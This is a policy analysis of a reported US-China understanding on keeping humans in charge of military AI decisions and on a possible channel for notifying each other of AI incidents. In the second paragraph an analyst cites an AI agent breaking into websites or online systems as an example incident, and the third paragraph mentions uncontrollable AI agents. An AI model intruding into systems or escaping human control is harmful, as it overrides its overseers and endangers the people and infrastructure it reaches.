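Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement restricts how a state uses a model, not what the model can do, so a state could comply while owning a model able to black out its rival's grid. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed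 to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A threshold for notifying another state of an AI incident seems more achievable for now than a ceiling on capabilities. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects the channel to be used if, for example, an AI agent breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one state notifies the other. That threshold would prompt talks after something had gone wrong, without certifying any model as safe.

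Bessent has said that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Both states might want to contain those dangers in others, but a ceiling would restrict their own models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
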